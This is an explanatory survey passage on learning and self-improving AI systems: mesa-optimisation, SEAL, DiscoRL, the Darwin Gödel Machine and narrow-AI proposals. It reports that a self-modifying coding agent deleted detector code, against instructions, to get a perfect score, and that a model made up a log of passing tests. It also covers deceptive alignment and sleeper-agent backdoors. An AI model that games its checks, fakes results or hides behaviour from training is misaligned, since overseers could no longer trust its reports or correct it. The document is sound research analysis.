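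Researchers disagree about how close such a network could come to the ideal. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical chapter on the theory, argues from the "no free lunch" lesson that no learning method is universal. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Sterkenburg's finding that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal's optimality properties. It proposes an ideal way to learn the starting weights, but notes that this is also impossible to compute.

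Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied predictors that are slightly worse than the ideal. If a predictor's training loss is η bits above the ideal, its extra prediction error, averaged over all environments, is at most of the order of η. In a single environment that makes up a share w of training, the extra error can be of the order of η/w, which is much larger than η when w is small.

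Their proof uses a predictor with a hidden fault. Suppose one training sequence in a million begins with a certain string. The predictor is perfect except after that string, when it gives 50–50 guesses for the next 10,000 symbols. This adds at most 10,000/1,000,000, or 0.01 bits, to its average loss, which a developer would hardly notice. But in an environment that always begins with that string and then follows a fixed pattern, all 10,000 predictions are no better than chance.

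Because the theorem concerns the worst case, it shows only that good average performance can't rule out such faults, not that trained networks have them. KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones is a similar case. Li and Teng also show that the risk shrinks when training includes more of the tasks that matter, which supports adding synthetic examples of rare but important tasks.

### Testing a learner

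A single score is a poor description of an agent whose performance changes as it gains experience. Suppose two invented agents get the following scores on a task that is new to both:

| Agent | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 5 | Attempt 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 55% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Q | 25% | 40% | 60% | 75% |

P would rank first on a test with one attempt, but Q would rank first on a test with eight. The full learning curve shows both how well an agent performs at first and how fast it improves.

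The curve should be measured on held-out tasks, since an agent that only recognises familiar tasks can also improve quickly. Kirsch and colleagues compared how much examples improved performance on familiar tasks, new tasks, and new tasks made from different images. Only the last two tests distinguish recognising a task from general learning. Evaluators should also clear the agent's memory between tasks and continue past the number of attempts used in training, where AdA stopped improving. They can also withhold feedback, as the DeepMind bandit team did, to check that the agent is learning from it.

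An average curve can rise even if the agent learns nothing on some tasks. The AdA team therefore often reported the 20th percentile, the score that the agent equals or beats on 80% of tasks. Larger networks and longer memories improved this score in particular. But the 20th percentile doesn't show how badly the agent does on the worst fifth of tasks, which could easily include a rare, dangerous failure.

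### Control when the learning comes after the test

An agent like AdA keeps learning after a reviewer has approved its weights, so a safety test has to cover possible histories as well as possible situations, and there are far more histories. For example, an agent might refuse a harmful request at first, then learn from a user's feedback that complying with some version of it earns reward.

Operators can clear the agent's memory to get back the agent they tested, a simple remedy they lack when new training changes a model's weights. They can also limit how long the memory lasts or repeat the tests after long sessions. Clearing or limiting the memory makes the agent less useful, though, because it also loses skills its users wanted it to acquire.

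### The mesa-optimisation argument

The outer loop rewards results and doesn't specify how the network should get them. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, including Mikulik, considered the possibility that training produces a network that is itself an optimiser. By this they meant that the network searches through possible outputs or plans for one that scores well on an objective represented inside it. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser, and its objective the mesa-objective. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

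1. In varied environments, a general search procedure may be easier to learn than a separate response to every situation, so training may favour it.
2. Training selects for behaviour, and different objectives can lead to the same behaviour on the training tasks.
3. The network may therefore pursue something other than what its developers rewarded, and this may not show until circumstances change.

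In the most worrying version, which the paper calls deceptive alignment, a capable network would detect that it was in training and behave well to avoid being modified.

RL² and AdA are evidence that training can produce a learning procedure that nobody wrote. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues stress that this procedure can differ from the outer algorithm in arbitrary ways. But the learned procedure need not be an optimiser in Hubinger's sense. Near-optimal play in a simple bandit requires only a record of wins and losses and a rule for choosing based on it, and Mikulik's networks seem to have had something like this. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues reported in 2023 that small transformers carry out steps resembling gradient descent when processing their input, and called this mesa-optimisation. However, those steps fit a model to the data in the input, which is very different from pursuing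 a goal in the world.

There is better evidence for the second step. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. It still played competently but was not pursuing the coin. The experiment shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but not that it searches for ways to achieve one, since a habit of running to the right would explain the behavior.

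The evidence on deception is more indirect. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. This suggests that hidden behaviour could survive safety training, but does not show how likely such behaviour is to arise unintentionally.

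Critics doubt that deception is likely. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), reject the argument that deception is probable because many objectives would lead to it. They argue that the same reasoning would predict that networks memorise their training data and fail on anything new, since there are many more ways to do that than to generalise. Yet networks usually generalise well. Others object that a network may be a collection of habits with no single objective. The first criticism weakens the case for deception, but it does much less to weaken the milder claim that training does not fully determine the objective, which the coin experiment supports.

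AdA receives both a description of its goal and the reward from its last step, and in training the reward always matched the description. So we can't tell from its scores whether it follows the description, the reward or some mixture of the two. An evaluator could find out by making them disagree, for example by describing the goal as holding a black cube but rewarding the agent for holding a yellow sphere.

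## DiscoRL, SEAL and the Darwin Gödel Machine: systems that change how they learn

Everything AdA learns about a task disappears when an operator clears its memory. Three systems from 2025 make changes that last longer. DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind, discovers a learning rule that other agents then use. SEAL, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a language model that writes its own training material and uses it to update its weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, rewrites the code around a language model.

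| System | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| AdA | The contents of its memory | Until an operator clears the memory |
| DiscoRL | The rule that updates an agent's weights | Indefinitely, since the finished rule can train any number of new agents |
| SEAL | The language model's weights | Until later updates erode it |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code around a language model | Through all later versions, unless one of them edits it out |

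People kept other parts of each system fixed, such as the score, the underlying model or the tests, and these limit how far it can improve by itself.

### DiscoRL: discovering a learning rule

In reinforcement learning, an update rule determines how an agent changes after each experience. Researchers normally write the rule as an equation. In one classic example, the agent keeps an estimate V of the future reward it expects from each situation, and corrects it by

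V(now) ← V(now) + α [r + V(next) − V(now)]

Here r is the reward the agent just received and α is a small step size. Suppose the agent rates its situation at 0.5, receives no reward, and arrives somewhere it rates at 0.9. If α is 0.1, the first rating rises to 0.54. People decided both that the agent should predict future reward and how it should correct its prediction.

DiscoRL leaves both decisions to a neural network called the meta-network. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) had each agent make some extra predictions with no preset meaning. The meta-network takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and defines a loss, the quantity that the agent then tries to reduce. In simplified form, the two loops are

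inner loop: θ ← θ − α ∇_θ L_η(θ)

outer loop: η ← η + β ∇_η J(θ)

- θ is an agent's weights, and η is the meta-network's weights.
- L_η is the loss that the meta-network defines.
- J is the reward that the agents earn after their updates.
- α and β are step sizes.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first the agents learn nothing useful. The outer loop uses results from a large population of agents, each in its own game. If agents get more reward after making slightly larger corrections to some prediction, the outer loop shifts the meta-network towards larger corrections. *GREMLIN* (2026), which follows the same procedure on a small budget, reports that DiscoRL replaced each agent after 20 million to 200 million steps.

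*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had already described a complete update rule learned in this way. Although the rule was learned only in toy environments, it achieved what the paper called "non-trivial performance" on Atari games. DiscoRL used much harder games from the start and produced two rules.

| Rule | Games used to discover it | Benchmarks it had not met |
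|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

The team reports that the discovered rules beat or were competitive with the best human-designed ones on several of these benchmarks. The rules improved with more training games and more varied ones, and they also worked for agents with many more weights than those used to discover them. The agents' extra predictions tracked useful things, such as whether a large reward was coming soon.

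Unlike AdA, which learns with its weights frozen, DiscoRL trains an agent from scratch on each unseen game, so only the learning rule transfers, not playing skill. Like AlphaZero's, its training method is reusable, but a machine found its central part.

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) credits Disco103 with matching or beating human-designed methods on Atari, ProcGen and Crafter, but of these only Crafter was not used to discover that rule. The paper also raises a situation that DiscoRL's training did not cover, in which two cooperating agents both learn and each update to one changes what the other experiences. A rule discovered with agents learning alone may not work well there.

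People still chose the games, the structure of the meta-network and the outer objective, which was reward in those games. They also wrote the outer loop's learning rule. Disco57 took about 600 million steps per game to reach its best form, or roughly 34 billion in total, and then the discovery stopped. The finished rule makes agents learn better but does not improve itself.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own lessons

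*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) compares SEAL to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. In the main experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. After being fine-tuned on the passage and the self-edit, the model answers questions about the passage without seeing either text.

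The fine-tuning is the inner loop, and the outer loop teaches the model to write self-edits that it learns well from. In each round, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the software tried each self-edit three times. The team then trained the model to produce the best self-edit for each passage. One round required 750 trial updates and took about six hours on two Nvidia H100 AI chips.

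After two rounds, the team tested SEAL on new passages.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own list, before any outer-loop training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own list, after two rounds (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

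Of the gain the paper highlights, from 33.5% to 47.0%, 6.2 points came from writing a list at all and 7.3 from learning to write better lists. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 in the first column is about seven of the 974 questions, so it could easily be due to chance.

Changing one line of the instructions by hand improved the model's score at least as much as the outer loop did. When asked to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing its implications, the model scored 49.4% before any outer-loop training, more than SEAL achieved after two rounds with the original request. Two rounds of training with the new request raised this to 55.6%, so the model did learn to teach itself better.

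Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on ARC puzzles, using a model with 1 billion parameters. Here a self-edit was a choice of settings, such as the learning rate, the number of passes over the examples, and whether to add altered copies of the grids. SEAL's settings led to a correct answer in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% for the same model before outer-loop training. However, the test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each. The team had also selected puzzles that the model could solve with the best settings people had found, which scored 100%. The result shows that a small model can learn to configure a training procedure, but it is weak evidence of the model's ability to solve ARC puzzles in general.

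*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. That paper and SEAL both restrict it to training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then uses to update the weights. People also supplied a fixed set of test questions along with the passages. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions, which would let it learn from any text. A misunderstanding of the passage could then affect the questions as well as the notes.

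Forgetting is a more immediate obstacle. A model stores all its knowledge in the same weights, so an update that stores one passage can damage what the model learned from another. The team gave SEAL a sequence of passages, updated it after each, and retested it on all the earlier ones. Its scores on earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse. The team had not trained it to retain what it learned, and suggests penalising self-edits that make it worse at earlier tasks. Keeping the passage in the model's input avoids the problem, and the model answered the questions well that way, but the input has limited space. SEAL stores the passage in its weights instead, which takes 30 to 45 seconds of computing for every self-edit it tries.

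Lasting updates also make the model harder to control. Each self-edit changes the model that a reviewer approved, and Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one narrow subject can affect behaviour on unrelated ones. An operator can restore a saved copy of the old weights if something goes wrong, but someone has to notice the problem first, and retesting the whole model after every passage would be very expensive.

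### From proof to trial and error

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much more ambitious kind of self-modification. His Gödel machine is a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it rewrites itself only after proving that the change would increase its expected utility, or how well it is expected to achieve its own goal.

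This is a strong guarantee, but almost no useful change can meet it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool might help one language model and hinder another, and nobody can prove in advance which will happen, so their system makes the change and tests it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with a simple coding agent, consisting of a language model that can run commands and edit files. It then repeats four steps:

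1. The software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, studies a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, producing a new agent.
4. The software tests the new agent on coding tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

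An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is its score and n is the number of working agents already descended directly from it. An agent that scores 50% and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. One that scores 30% and has none gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to try the weaker but unexplored agent. This helps because a change that lowers the score at first may make a later improvement possible. Two of the ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their own parents.

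### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix real problems in published software, and Polyglot tests whether it can write programs in several languages. After about two weeks and 80 new agents, the best score on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. A separate run raised the score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were sensible engineering. For example, the original agent could only replace whole files, and later versions could replace a single piece of text. Other versions made several attempts at a task and used a language model to pick the best.

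The team also ran versions with parts of the method removed. The Polyglot scores below come from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, so each edit builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
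| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The third row matters most for the claim of self-improvement. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 of the 30 points even when the editor never improved, so most of the gain came from trying many changes and keeping an archive. The other 11 points are evidence that agents that got better at coding also got better at improving agents. The share of new agents that could still edit code also supports this: it was 51.3% in the full DGM, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every edit.

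Selecting the highest-scoring of many agents also overstates its ability, because some agents score well by luck. The best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the sample that guided the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench search used at most 200 tasks to test an agent. On that many tasks, an agent that can solve half of all such tasks will score more than 3.5 points above or below 50% about a third of the time. A Gödel machine that proved its changes were improvements would not have this problem.

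Researchers later raised doubts about SWE-bench. The DGM team used SWE-bench Verified, a version in which people had checked that every task was solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) rates the benchmark "Flawed". These faults make a score of 50% hard to interpret. They cast less doubt on the improvement from 20% to 50%, since both agents used the same language model and faced the same kind of tests, although better tools may have helped the model to use solutions it had memorised.

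Results with other language models are a better check on whether the changes were generally useful.

| Benchmark | Model during the search | Model in this test | Original agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
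| Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results fit that conclusion, but the Polyglot gains of just over one point are too small to support it. The changes found in the Polyglot search may mostly work around weaknesses specific to o3-mini. The best SWE-bench agent did transfer to Polyglot, where it scored 28.9% compared with the original agent's 14.2%.

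The DGM's language models stayed frozen, so although its harness improved, it never became a better learner in the sense of needing fewer examples. It also couldn't change the archive, the method of choosing parents or the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model limits what the DGM can achieve, and they don't know whether a longer run would have kept improving it. They propose letting a future version rewrite its own training script and update its model, which would remove the most important of these limits.

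According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the quality of all of an agent's descendants. This addresses the DGM's weak assumption that the agent with the best coding score is also the best at producing improved agents.

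### Gaming the score

The team also used the DGM to try to fix a fault in its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary command and its result instead of running a real one. In one case it made up a log in which six tests passed. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that the agent later treated such logs as real and concluded that its changes had passed the tests.

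To detect this, the software added markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Agents that used real tools without imitating calls could score up to 2. One agent reached 1.67 without cheating, partly by removing invented results from its output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had deleted the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector could no longer identify imitated calls.

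Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. They caught this case because the archive records every code change and people reviewed it. That safeguard depends on the changes staying few and readable. The Decoder's list of precautions also includes limits on modifications and sandboxing, which isolates the agents from other systems.

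A proof requirement would not have prevented the deletion. If a Gödel machine's utility were the detector's score, it could correctly prove that deleting the markers increases its utility. The proof would establish only that the change increases the machine's utility, not that the utility matches what people wanted. AIXI has the same weakness when it covers the camera used to score its cleaning.

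### Generating the tasks as well

In 2019, Jeff Clune, one of the DGM's senior researchers, proposed a broader programme called AI-generating algorithms. Peng (2021), in *A Brief Survey of Associations Between Meta-Learning and General AI*, divides it into three components: learning the architecture, learning the learning algorithm, and generating increasingly complex tasks for the learner. Clune hoped the three together would produce general AI without people designing each part by hand.

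DiscoRL covers the second component. The DGM covers something like the first, although it redesigns the software around a network rather than the network itself. *GREMLIN* combines the second and third on a small scale by learning an update rule in randomly generated environments. It used 224.8 million steps, less than 1% of Disco57's total.

A system that has mastered a fixed benchmark has nothing left to learn from it. Generating new tasks would remove this limit, but the system would also need a way to tell useful tasks from pointless ones. Peng warns that unlimited generation may not produce the tasks that best address a learner's weaknesses, and suggests using another learner to guide the generation. Someone must then decide what the second learner should aim for. If the system also chose its own tests, a rising score would no longer be good evidence of progress, so evaluators would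 need held-out tasks that the system could not influence.

### AI doing AI research

At AI companies in 2026, language models help build their own successors. This process has fewer fixed parts than the DGM, because it can change the next model's weights, its training method and the tests it has to pass. But people still direct much of the work. Anthropic reports that human code review has become the bottleneck as its model Claude generates more code (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*).

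This is an example of Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a fraction p of a project by a factor of s, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If writing code takes 60% of a project's time and AI makes coding ten times faster, the whole project goes about 2.2 times faster. Even instant coding would make it only 2.5 times faster. The share of code that a model writes is therefore a poor measure of how much it accelerates research.

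Anthropic tried a broader measure in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings, and it has an interest in its product appearing capable. The rise is large enough that some of it is probably real, but leading a quarter of the work does not mean that research goes a quarter faster. The estimate also doesn't measure how much each improved model helps to build the next.

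That last quantity determines whether the process can sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a feedback loop, which almost any technology has, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up progress even if human labour, computing and other outside inputs don't grow. It derives the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration from elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%.

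Suppose, in a simplified feedback loop, that making AI 1% better increases research output by 0.6%, and that 1% more research output makes AI 0.8% better. Each improvement then leads to another that is 0.48 times as large. An initial gain of 10% is followed by gains of 4.8%, 2.3% and so on, which shrink toward zero and add up to about 19%. If making AI 1% better instead increased research output by 1.5%, each improvement would be 1.2 times as large as the one before, and the gains would keep growing. The two cases can look alike at the start because AI is improving AI in both.

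Fully automating research would not necessarily produce self-sustaining acceleration, although *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that some writers treat it as sufficient. AI might do all the research and still run into steadily harder problems or a shortage of computing power. The 11 points that self-improvement added in the DGM experiment are a small example of feedback, but the experiment doesn't show whether the next 80 agents would have gained more or less than the first 80. Anthropic's index doesn't supply the missing elasticities for research at a whole company.

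Anthropic describes three possible futures, which The Decoder summarises. In the first, progress levels off or runs short of energy and chips. In the second, efficiency keeps rising while people keep control of the direction, so that a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. The third is full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic places itself on the second path and considers the first unlikely because it sees no levelling off so far. The lack of levelling off is weak evidence about the long run, since growth that will later level off can look exponential early on. Anthropic has also called for a verifiable way for laboratories in several countries to slow or pause development together, arguing that a pause by one of them would only change who leads.

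## Proposals and experiments for keeping AI systems narrow

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that faster AI research would more naturally lead to many systems that each do a limited job than to a single system that can do everything. Others have since proposed laws that would reward developers for limiting their systems, and researchers have tried to build models that lack particular skills or knowledge.

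### Many services in place of one agent

*The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), the slides for a workshop talk, gives the argument in a few steps:

1. People create AI systems through research and development, and use them to perform tasks.
2. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so AI can automate more and more of it.
3. This speeds up the creation of new systems, including better tools for creating systems.
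4. Eventually, people can get a system for almost any task they want done.

Drexler calls these systems services. A glossary entry edited by Kaj Sotala (2020) defines a service as an AI system that produces a limited result for some task, using limited resources and time.

Suppose an airline wants to predict which of its engines will need repair. In Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) model, some services would interpret the request and ask for missing details, and others would design, train and test a predictor. The airline would receive only the predictor. If it later wanted a program to schedule its crews, the same development services would build a second system, and the engine predictor would never have to learn scheduling. Drexler writes that the "C" in CAIS fills the role of the "G" in AGI, because the collection as a whole is general even if none of the finished products is.

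In this scheme, the development services learn new tasks, and the products can stay fixed. AlphaZero similarly used one training method to produce a separate player for each game.

An AI service can still have very broad knowledge. Drexler's main example is translation, which might benefit from a deep understanding of history, chemistry and engineering. The task is still limited, because it ends once the service has translated the text. Drexler wants to limit a service's task and resources, which is less strict than requiring it to be narrow in the sense of having few abilities.

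He argues that a single general agent would add little to such a collection. It would need the same abilities, and its developers would also have to fit them into one system and give it goals that led it to do every useful task and nothing harmful. With separate services, developers can test each part by itself, reuse parts that work, and have independent systems check one another's proposals.

### Stricter rules for a combination of properties

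Drexler described his framework as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre relies much more on law. He argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and proposes rules that become stricter as a system acquires more of these properties.

- Strong autonomy means that a system can carry out complex, many-step tasks in the real world without much human oversight, or that someone could easily make it do so.
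- Strong generality means a wide range of uses, including tasks the developers did not train it for, and a significant ability to learn new ones.
- Strong intelligence means matching human experts on the tasks the system does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
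| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limited risk, plus features such as a permanent off switch |
| 4 | Any model above the computing caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

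A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. One proposal would cap computation at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total for training and 10²⁰ per second when the model runs, until countries agreed to lift the caps.

Aguirre expects regulation to take years, so he would change liability law first. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, paying for any harm even if nobody proved them at fault. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used little computing power. Aguirre hopes this would lead companies to build what he calls Tool AI, such as narrow expert systems and general assistants that cannot act alone.

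Some of his classifications are debatable. For example, he lists MuZero as strongly general, but each trained copy plays only one game, so the label fits the training method better than the trained model. He also concedes that improving one property a lot tends to improve the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. If he is right, tier 2 would contain few highly capable general models, because a user could move one into tier 3 by adding a harness that lets it act.

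### Objections to relying on narrow systems

One objection to narrow systems is that general ones are cheaper and more convenient. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe that the best systems in any domain are now general, and that developers usually make a specialist by fine-tuning a general model. A company that buys one model for coding, translation and customer service also avoids maintaining three. Drexler acknowledges that critics expect his approach to be expensive to develop. He replies that developers already build broad systems by joining specialised parts, such as the vision and planning components of a self-driving car, and that automation will make new parts easier to produce.

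The market has since moved towards general models, which is evidence for the objection. A defender of CAIS could answer that a general model performing one translation is still providing a limited service, but the model's weights still contain all its other abilities. Aguirre proposes changing the incentives. He notes that developers already make smaller, more specialised models because large ones are expensive to run, and liability and computing caps would give them more reason to do so. Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that specialised systems perform better would also help if it held for more tasks.

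Drexler expects people to build AGI unless someone actively stops them, because so many want to, so he does not think low demand alone will prevent general agents. He regards open-ended agents such as "money-maximizers" as a particularly difficult problem. Advanced services would make such agents easier to build.

Another objection is that limited services might behave like one general agent when connected. A planner, a web browser, a program that writes code and a payment system could together carry out a project that none of them could complete alone. Drexler accepts that connected services might develop unintended, risky, agent-like behaviour, and he sees no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents. He proposes independent checks and further study of when this behaviour arises.

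Using several checkers helps only if they have different weaknesses. If two checkers each miss one bad plan in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about one in a hundred. If both are versions of the same general model, they may miss the same plans, and then the second checker adds nothing. The trend towards a few widely used general models therefore weakens this safeguard.

Aguirre also favours combining components, and he accepts that the resulting system may be highly general and capable if people can understand and control it. For any part that acts by itself, he wants a numerical probability of failure and a good reason to believe the number. A mathematical proof could provide that reason, but in 2025 he wrote that this was feasible only for fairly short programs and simple properties. A regulator would have to classify the combination as a whole, since four tier 1 components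 could make up a tier 3 system.

Narrowness limits how many kinds of harm a system can do, but not how severe each can be. Aguirre's scheme, which assigns tiers by counting a system's properties, would put a passive expert system for a hazardous field of science in tier 1, but he says that such a system should probably go in a higher tier. The scheme therefore needs exceptions based on what a system is expert in.

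### Why some skills may need broad training

These proposals assume that developers can build strong narrow systems. Michaud and colleagues tested this with invented tasks in which a network receives 64 random binary digits and control digits that specify which ones to count. In each of four simple tasks, the network must determine whether a particular group of four digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. In the hard task, it must do the same for all 16 of these digits together. A network that uses only 15 of them does no better than chance, so partial progress on the hard task doesn't improve its score.

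The team trained 40 networks on all five tasks and 40 on the hard task alone. Within two billion examples, 27 of the networks trained on all five tasks had learned the hard one, even though it made up only a fifth of their examples. None of the networks trained on the hard task alone had learned it.

The simple tasks probably help because they supply intermediate answers. Suppose the four groups contain three, two, one and four 1s. The simple answers are odd, even, odd and even. Two odd groups make an even total, so the answer to the hard task is "even". A network that has already learned the simple tasks has to combine four answers instead of 16 digits. Networks with two hidden layers learned faster than those with one, which fits this explanation, since the first layer can find the four answers and the second can combine them. But networks with one hidden layer also benefited from the simple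 tasks, so the simple tasks must also help in some other way.

Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and don't know how strong the effect is in practice. They cite AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess by playing only chess, and self-driving cars as examples of systems that do not need the broad training of a language model. Aguirre points out, however, that driving reliably requires extensive knowledge of the real world.

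If a useful skill needs broad training, a developer has to train a general model first and then make a narrow one from it. One way to do this is distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to match the output probabilities of a large "teacher". Aguirre's rules would count the teacher's training as part of the student's, so a small model distilled from a prohibited one would also be prohibited.

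### Cutting down a general model

Pruning, an alternative to distillation, removes parts of an existing network. Michaud and colleagues switched off each neuron in turn, measured how much this changed the network's error on the skill they wanted to keep, and removed the neurons that made the least difference. They tried this on a small network that had learned two separate families of odd-or-even tasks, to see if they could keep one family and remove the other.

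The two skills often shared neurons. The team pruned the network as much as it could while still being able to restore the wanted skill with brief retraining. After this pruning, it could often restore part of the unwanted skill too. The result varied with the network's random starting weights.

The team got a cleaner separation by first training the network further on the wanted skill while minimising

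error + λ Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θ_i²)

Here g is the group of weights belonging to one neuron, θ_i is a weight in that group, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the network needs one weight of 3 and another of 4. The sum is 3 + 4 = 7 if they belong to different neurons, but √(9 + 16) = 5 if they belong to the same one. Training therefore tends to concentrate the wanted skill in fewer neurons and shrink the weights of the others towards zero. After this step, the team could not restore the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

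Pruning also did better than distillation in two more realistic tests. In the first, small networks had to recognise handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy. Networks pruned from a larger one reached this level with fewer neurons and fewer examples than networks distilled or trained from scratch, which could not reliably reach it with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

In the second test, the team pruned a language model with about a billion parameters and then trained it further on Python code. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned model predicted Python code better than models trained from scratch or distilled from a model with 8 billion parameters. Michaud and colleagues call this finding tentative because they did not tune each model's settings. The comparison also leaves out the expense of training the general model.

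Removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python, once the model had some further training. So the method had not found a separate set of Python neurons, and much of the pruned model's performance apparently came from the further training. The team did not test what the pruned digit and language models could still do outside their intended tasks. The results show that pruning can produce a small model that is good at Python, but not that the model has lost its other abilities.

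Michaud and colleagues connect this to an open question about what makes models general. If generality comes from a large collection of separate skills, it should be possible to extract one and get a strong narrow system. If it comes from a single algorithm that all the skills depend on, it may be hard to make a narrow system as strong as a general one.

### Leaving hazardous knowledge out

An otherwise general model may be safe enough if it lacks one dangerous body of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to create such models by removing text related to biological threats from the training data. They then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

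Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. About 92% of the documents in the main training set were not flagged. In one version, the team removed all the flagged documents. In another, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage of training and returned the harmless ones, so that filtering removed less ordinary science. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

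The team tested the models on public multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. The unfiltered model scored about 50%, compared with 25% for guessing. But always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so the standard test was a poor measure of knowledge. The team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no loss of ability on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading.

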